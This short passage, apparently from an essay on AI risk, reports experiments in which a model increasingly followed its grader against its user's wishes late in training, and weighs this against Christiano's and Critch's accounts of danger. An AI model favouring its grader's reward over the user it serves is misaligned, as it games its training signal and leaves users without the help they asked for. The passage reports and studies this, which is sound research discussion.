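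In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, a model increasingly followed its grader against its user's wishes late in training, which supports one part of Christiano's account. The results don't count against Critch, because companies under commercial pressure may be more likely to train and release such models. Researchers can't yet estimate how much danger would remain with aligned systems, because they don't have a reliable way to check that a model is aligned.
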